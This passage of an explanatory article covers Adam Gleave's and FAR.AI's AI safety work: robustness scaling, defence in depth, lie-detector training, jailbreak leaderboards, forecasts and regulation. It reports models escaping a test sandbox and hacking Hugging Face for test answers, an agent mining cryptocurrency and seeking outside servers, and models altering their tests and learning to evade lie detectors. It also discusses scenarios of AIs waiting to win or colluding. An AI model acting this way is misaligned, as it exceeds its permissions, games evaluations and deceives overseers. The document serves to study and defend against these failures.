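Other readers questioned whether the Go results mattered. One LessWrong commenter called the cyclic attack "a curiosity at best", a weakness of one type of network that new training would almost certainly fix. The later experiments weakened this view, since new attackers beat all three defences and the weakness also appeared in a different type of network. Another commenter found the result impressive but unsurprising, and wondered why people didn't seem to care about such failures. Gleave answered that AI researchers might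 largely agree on the facts and differ over how far to adopt the habits of security engineers, who assume that someone will look for the worst case.

After the Go results, Gleave expected less from scale but did not dismiss it. He knew that image classifiers become harder to fool when they train on more data, and that the kind of search KataGo uses would find the best move given unlimited time. One commenter speculated that Go networks might be about a thousand times too small to get rid of most such flaws.

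The 2023 agenda warned that robustness might continue to lag behind capability. It proposed testing this by measuring how fast each improved as models grew. If robustness improved more slowly, the gap would widen.

FAR.AI began publishing results from language models the following year. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) introduced the question to a general audience, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) presented the full study. Larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had training specifically for safety. When trained against attacks, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computing power. For every model in the study, attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did, but the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with large enough models.

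These results support Gleave's claim that capability doesn't bring robustness automatically. They leave it less clear whether the gap must keep growing, and the finding that larger models learn from fewer examples supports Greenblatt. The comparison itself is also problematic, as Gleave later acknowledged, because nobody knows the right scale for measuring either capability or safety, and a different scale can make two converging lines diverge.

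### Defence in depth

In 2025, Gleave's main answer to unreliable safeguards was defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that a failure must get past all of them. The 2023 agenda already included it as a suggestion for helper models. He made a fuller case for it in September 2025 in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

If three safeguards each let through 1% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one attack in a thousand exploits a flaw that all three share, about a thousand times as many get through, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same flaw won't stop those attacks.

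Gleave compared the layers to the digits of a PIN. A three-digit PIN is easy to guess because it has only 1,000 combinations, while a 12-digit PIN has a trillion. But a thief who can find out which digit is wrong can guess the 12-digit PIN one digit at a time, in at most 120 tries. Similarly, an attacker must not be able to tell which safeguard stopped an attack.

Gleave argues for a defence with layers different enough to fail separately, but current safeguards often fall short of this. Developers tend to build several layers from the same underlying model, and attacks on one model often work on others, even those with a different design and training data. FAR.AI has broken the safeguards on leading companies' deployed models.

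He also thought it would work much better in some situations than in others. An AI system that has no memory between sessions, can't communicate with other systems and gets only one try is in a difficult position, as is a person working alone who loses their account when caught. Gleave was much less confident about a company that lets thousands of AI agents work freely on its own computers and checks only their final output. He would want that company to check throughout the work, for example by running the same job again from a slightly different starting point and comparing the results, like questioning two prisoners separately. To deceive the company, the agents would have to mislead it in the same way each time without communicating.

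Labenz presented Gleave with the view of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had recently been on the podcast. As Labenz described it, Mowshowitz thinks defence in depth gains a little time at best. He expects the layers to all fail together, for the same reason, when AI systems do something nobody planned for. At about the same point, he expects the systems to be smart enough to hold back until they are confident of winning, so there will be no failed attempts to learn from.

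Gleave agreed that the layers are often closely related. But he didn't expect AI systems to conspire to wait until they were sure of success, and he thought developers could get a warning even if they did. Developers could train a copy of a model to attack the safeguards. This would show whether such a model could defeat them, but not whether the original model would try.

This answers the worry about patient AI systems well, provided the training brings out everything the model can do. It answers the worry about the unexpected less well, because people can only test for attacks that they or the trained copy think of. Gleave thought there was a small but real chance that some unforeseen behaviour would appear too suddenly for developers to learn by trial and error.

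Gleave may also have become more optimistic about safeguards since then. Labenz introduced him in mid-2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, as having been "fairly bearish" until recently about defences against people who use AI to cause harm.

### Training models with lie detectors

Gleave thought his disagreement with Mowshowitz might ultimately be about whether training a model against a bad behaviour stops the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it better. FAR.AI has studied this using lie detectors, helper models that estimate whether another model is being deceptive. Gleave considers deception close to the core of the safety problem, because people could ask an honest model what it was trying to do.

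Chris Cundy and Gleave introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity, using a small set of answers they knew to be truthful or deceptive. The detector then screened the answers that people would rate for training. Answers it flagged went to expensive reviewers who could recognise a lie, and the rest went to cheap reviewers who preferred lies they didn't notice. A lie that got past the detector could therefore still earn a high reward.

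How often the models lied depended heavily on the detector, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*. With one training method, the model generated many answers and learned which ones scored well. When the detector caught only about 35% of lies, these models lied in about 85% of their answers. The rate fell to as low as 7% once the detector caught more than 75%. A second method, in which the model learned from fixed pairs of answers, produced about half as much lying on average, and the rate never went above 65%, probably because the model had less opportunity to discover what the detector would miss. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest original model also helped.

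These results fit the helper-model argument well. Models learned to exploit a weak helper, and the remedies included two that the 2023 agenda had favoured: limiting how far training can push the model and giving it less freedom to search for the helper's errors.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Gleave, found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) that larger models produced less undetected deception, even though they might be expected to be better at fooling the detector. They tested Meta's Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar trend, though it was noisier when the detector caught fewer lies.

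A rate of 14% is still high given that the detector catches 99% of lies in the answers the researchers used for training. The 14% applies to what the model does after training, and the largest model had apparently still learned some ways to lie without setting off the detector.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that they could do without the expensive reviewers during training. Rejecting every suspicious answer worked almost as well, so long as the detector rarely flagged honest ones. Detectors trained on different data did not meet that condition. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the right data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. These detectors let through no more lies, but a company using them would have to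 pay reviewers to check many more honest answers.

The test was also somewhat artificial. Every lie was recognisable from the conversation, so a model that only read the text could do better than the detector. The researchers did not test models that reason at length before answering.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test such models and found a more serious limitation. It first tried four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. It then tried them on 13 reasoning models trained to deceive. The three detectors that relied on a model's internal activity or word probabilities did much worse, while the fourth read the model's written reasoning.

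Gleave had recognised a version of this problem in the 2025 interview. None of the methods he discussed dealt well with a model that was already highly deceptive before its safety training began, though he thought there were strong reasons not to expect such a model. FAR.AI was trying to build such models on purpose, and early results suggested that it could, but it was unclear whether anything like ordinary training would produce them. He thought that careful training and scalable oversight could keep AI systems safe up to about human level and probably a little beyond, but he didn't know whether they would work after that.

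## Timelines, risk estimates and comments on AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

In September 2025, Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that people mean "radically different things" by terms such as AGI. He gave separate dates for three levels of AI capability, which he called powerful tools, powerful agents and powerful organisations.

### Three levels of capability

A powerful tool can do the work of a technical expert in one field, but a person still directs it, so the main danger is misuse. Gleave's example was an AI system that finds security flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. He said that perhaps a few hundred thousand people could do this before, and that soon anyone with a computer science undergraduate's knowledge might be able to.

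A powerful agent breaks into a computer, gives itself more access, spreads to other machines and copies itself elsewhere, all on its own. An AI system would need the same abilities to escape its developers' control. A powerful organisation is a group of AI systems that can do all the work of a medium-sized company, such as a software consultancy, without any people.

Counting from September 2025, Gleave's estimates were:

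| Level | Gleave's main estimate | Earlier date he thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools | Already here for persuasion; late 2026 to late 2027 for cybersecurity | None given |
| Powerful agents | 2030–2032 | 2027–2028 |
| Powerful organisations | About 2039 | 2030 |

Gleave expected people to disagree most about the long gap between agents and organisations. He thought it possible but unlikely that a developer with an AI agent able to do a skilled person's work could run thousands of copies and have them form a company, because he expected AI skills to stay uneven. AI systems do well where there is a lot of data, as in programming, or where success is easy to specify. They do worse at long, vague tasks such as finding a good business idea and working out how to test it. An all-AI company would also have to compete with human entrepreneurs who used AI for everything AI did well.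 The all-AI company could hire a person to make up for poor graphic design, but not so easily for poor judgement about how to run the business.

Gleave also thought AI systems learn inefficiently. They train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still struggle with things people find easy. Developers don't usually keep training a model on each user's work, so anything it learns on the job has to fit into the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Gleave compared this to hiring brilliant graduates who can read the company's documents but are always on their first day, when, in his experience, hardly anyone is useful.

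He didn't consider this a fundamental obstacle. Developers could train models to keep better notes, or find a reliable way to keep training them for particular tasks. He expected gradual improvement but thought a new network design might solve the problem much sooner.

Labenz, the host, expected shorter timelines. He argued that researchers were still getting so much out of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that other designs received little attention. Once progress with transformers slowed, perhaps a hundred times as many capable researchers would be looking for a replacement as before the transformer's invention, and he doubted that finding one would be very hard. This is a good reason to expect many attempts, but weak evidence about when one will succeed.

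Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University who writes about risks to humanity's future, holds views closer to Gleave's. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He also thought that AI systems improving their own successors probably wouldn't set off an explosion in capability.

### The forecast and events in 2026

In March 2024, Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that he expected AI systems to be doing hacking work within two years that required increasingly specialised people. In perhaps ten years, they might do things that no human could do unaided. The two-year forecast held up well. By the time he returned to the show in July 2026, Google had caught an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw.

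Gleave's forecast for powerful agents now looks too slow. During internal tests, an OpenAI model found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software and used it to escape its test environment. It then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Earlier, an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere. Gleave found the Alibaba case more worrying in some ways, because the agent was gathering resources and might have copied itself outside the company's systems.

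Neither agent did everything on Gleave's list, and he had set the standard at the level of the best human penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems. But both cases were known less than a year after he gave 2030–2032 as his median, and Labenz described the leading models as already "performing elite cyberattacks", so even an estimate of 2027–2028 may have been too late.

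These events are weaker evidence about powerful organisations, because the OpenAI model had a narrow goal with a clear measure of success, the kind of work Gleave expected AI to master first. Still, he had said that powerful organisations might arrive by 2030 if combining agents turned out to be enough, and the rapid progress of agents should make that more likely. He does not seem to have published new dates.

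### The outcomes Gleave expects

In the July 2026 interview, Gleave put the existential risk from AI, usually defined as the risk of human extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover, at about 10% over the next few decades. He thought careful engineering, a good safety culture and thorough testing before each release could cut this to about 1% without any major research breakthroughs. He compared such an avoidable disaster to losing a game by scoring an own goal.

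The 10% can't be compared with his 2019 estimates, which were mostly about the chance of facing a significant risk of harm. He gave no calculation for the 10% and said he struggled to define the question. The 1% is harder to accept because the next few decades would probably include systems well beyond human level, and in 2025 he didn't know whether current methods would work on them. He did want developers to keep testing for signs that the problem was harder than he thought.

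Gleave thinks humanity will most likely muddle through. In the scenario he described in 2025, AGI is about as well aligned as current models, and developers fix its errors as they appear. A few companies and governments hold great power, and inequality is enormous, but people are still far better off than today. Parts of the economy run without humans, and some of those parts are wasteful. Gleave compared people in this scenario to the third son of a European noble family, who has a comfortable life and some influence but little say in the most important decisions, though he admitted that the daughters may not have done so well.

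The future could be much better than this if AI systems can have good lives, since Gleave sees no reason to value a mind less because it runs on silicon. But their lives could also be terrible. Factory farming exists because it is cheap, not because customers want animals to suffer, and AI systems that live in fear of being shut down might similarly be more productive than contented ones. An AI arms race could also use up much of the new wealth. Gleave thought these bad outcomes were less likely than not and that good government could prevent them.

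Gleave accepts that some gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and political roles, has already begun. FAR.AI received so many job applications written by AI that it had to start using AI to screen them. But he thinks people are unlikely to lose all their influence this way, because a slow process gives them time to respond. If AI screening led to worse hires, FAR.AI could recruit through personal contacts, use more work trials or charge applicants a dollar. Other companies would also have a reason to sell better screening tools. He stressed that AI would compete with humans who use AI, not with humans alone.

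Labenz asked how people would keep their property, or any rights at all, once AI was driving the economy. Gleave agreed that human influence would be "no longer structurally guaranteed". Until now, every large company and government, even a dictatorship, has needed people to run it. His answer is most convincing for the period when people using AI can still outperform AI on its own. By his forecast, that advantage could end around 2039. The hiring example has a similar weakness. FAR.AI can change its methods because it still controls its money and decisions, but people would be losing that kind of control.

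Gleave thought things could still go badly wrong if a group of people seized power while the world was too complicated for others to see what was happening. He also thought AI systems might collude against humans, though he had seen little evidence that they would want to. A third possibility was that a single rogue AI might take over others through their security flaws, but he expected human attackers to try that first.

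### How AI companies behave

In 2025, Gleave worried most that companies would cut corners on problems they could solve. He pointed out that strong encryption has existed for a long time, but secrets still leak because people implement it badly. When FAR.AI broke the safeguards on leading models, the cause was often a similar implementation mistake rather than a basic flaw in the method.

Gleave called the companies' approach "just-in-time safety". They could see from the trend that their models would soon be able to do something dangerous, but they did little until a release was close, then rushed to train a filter. He thought they might get away with this, but it left them little safety margin if a model did something unexpected. FAR.AI had seen a harmless example in a research project that involved training a model to hide its abilities. The model started calling itself "Stein" and talking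 about itself in the third person, although nothing in the training data mentioned Stein.

Gleave also thought that people had got too used to models cheating and deceiving. Researchers had predicted this behaviour as much as ten years earlier, and he had hoped they were wrong. Now models altered the tests meant to check their code, and people often played it down, though he said they would have been "freaking out" five years earlier.

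AI models have continued to cheat. The UK's AISI reported in July 2026 that all five leading models it evaluated had cheated, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs on ordinary tasks in November 2026.

Gleave saw the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of monitoring more than of alignment. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards against hacking for the test and might have encouraged it to behave this way. But as far as he could tell from public information, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. He didn't think OpenAI was the most reckless developer, or that its security was worse than a typical American company's. He concluded that ordinary good security was no longer enough to contain such models. He thought other developers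 were probably only three to six months behind.

Gleave doesn't think money is the obstacle. In 2024 he noted that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had just announced $70 billion of investment in computing power for AI. Gleave reckoned that 1% of this, $700 million, would come close to doubling spending on AI safety.

### FAR.AI's tests of released models

Gleave suggested a consumer report on the safety of AI models in October 2023, in the AGI Show podcast episode *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*. FAR.AI released something similar in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It tested four models with about 1,500 jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the harmful questions in one field, such as cyberattacks or explosives.

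Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 each. These two models held up much better on biological weapons than on chemical or nuclear weapons. Gleave thought biology was somewhat easier to protect, but also that the developers hadn't tried very hard in other areas.

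Withstanding these attacks is only a minimum standard. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and Gleave said that a determined expert could still find a universal jailbreak for the OpenAI and Anthropic models within weeks. The leaderboard also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. In May 2026, it got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in at least 98% of attempts in every field it tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

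Google's newer model also did worse than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's November tests. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at 1.4%, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

FAR.AI also found that companies disagreed about which jailbreaks were serious. One developer would treat a jailbreak as a top priority, while another would say fixing it was not on its roadmap. Gleave called for a common severity standard and suggested that companies share the questions they train their models to refuse. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed such a standard, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The standard rates a jailbreak on the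 capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared rating would make it harder for companies to dismiss a serious problem, but would not force them to fix it.

### Regulation and international agreements

Gleave thinks regulators often face a "false dichotomy" between holding back useful technology and hardly regulating it. He complained that a billion-dollar training run faced fewer regulations than a new sandwich shop in San Francisco. His solution is largely technical. Researchers would develop a safety method, show that it works on large models without making them less useful, and persuade companies to adopt it. Governments could then require companies to use it or something at least as good. FAR.AI held conferences in Washington in 2025 and 2026 to bring researchers and policymakers together.

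In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argued that safety methods should be good enough to give companies a competitive advantage, because leading developers now work in several countries and the least safe model limits how safe people are.

This works for methods that require little sacrifice from companies, but some of Gleave's own examples suggest that companies don't always adopt even these. He wants developers to remove dangerous material, such as papers on making anthrax, from their training data. Most users would never notice, but the practice hasn't become standard, perhaps because companies don't want to change the most expensive stage of training.

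At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that companies tell each other before training models that reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Such reasoning would make the models harder to monitor. The companies wouldn't have to explain how they did it, but many were reluctant because they thought even this would reveal too much. Gleave concluded that a third party would probably have to step in. He had also said in 2025 that companies weren't willing to accept large losses in performance for safety. When a safety method reduces performance that much, at least the first company to adopt it has to choose between innovation and safety.

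Better verification might reduce some of this distrust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop, held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, on how outsiders could check claims about AI systems without full access to them. One technique was the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that a company was keeping to an agreement, but it wouldn't help if the company objected to disclosing the statement itself, as in the dispute over readable reasoning. Outsiders also need good tests to verify. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting, mentions safety evaluations that give models only a fraction of the computing power they have in real use.

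Gleave has long wanted international standards too. In 2024 he said that this work couldn't be left to the United States and Britain, and pointed to FAR.AI's dialogue with senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. He also contributed to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international document on AI safety, as did people from Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

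By 2026 he had a more specific reason to work with China. He thought that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, most people who wanted to misuse AI would probably switch to open-weight models, which mostly come from China. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so he thought the two countries could agree on similar safety standards, perhaps as a condition of access to each other's markets. He considered the idea of a race somewhat overrated because China was mainly trying not to be left behind. But he was sceptical of a joint pause, which he thought would be unstable and would have to take other countries into account if it lasted more than a year.

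Labenz also asked whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator, an organisation outside government with legal authority to oversee AI companies. Gleave said FAR.AI had the skills but no plan to do so, though it would be interested if nobody else took on the role. He said it was on good terms with companies and governments "because we don't actually have any hard power", and that as a regulator it would lose some of its ability to bring them together at events and advise them. It could avoid this conflict by moving either the regulation or the events into a separate organisation.

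He is probably right about this trade-off, since companies have less reason to cooperate with someone who can punish them for what they reveal. But without the power to punish, FAR.AI can't do much when a company says that fixing a serious jailbreak is not on its roadmap. It has since gained some other influence. The leaderboard could embarrass companies that do badly, and in February 2026 the European Commission chose FAR.AI to lead research supporting the EU's AI Act, including assessments of leading models. FAR.AI still can't penalise companies, but its findings may help a regulator do so. Gleave also sits on the board of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

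The United States relies more on state laws and voluntary commitments. In mid-2026, WIRED reported that California and New York required leading developers to publish safety reports, and that Illinois would soon require outside audits of their safety practices. US companies also agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors, but FAR.AI does not appear to have announced any role in those audits.
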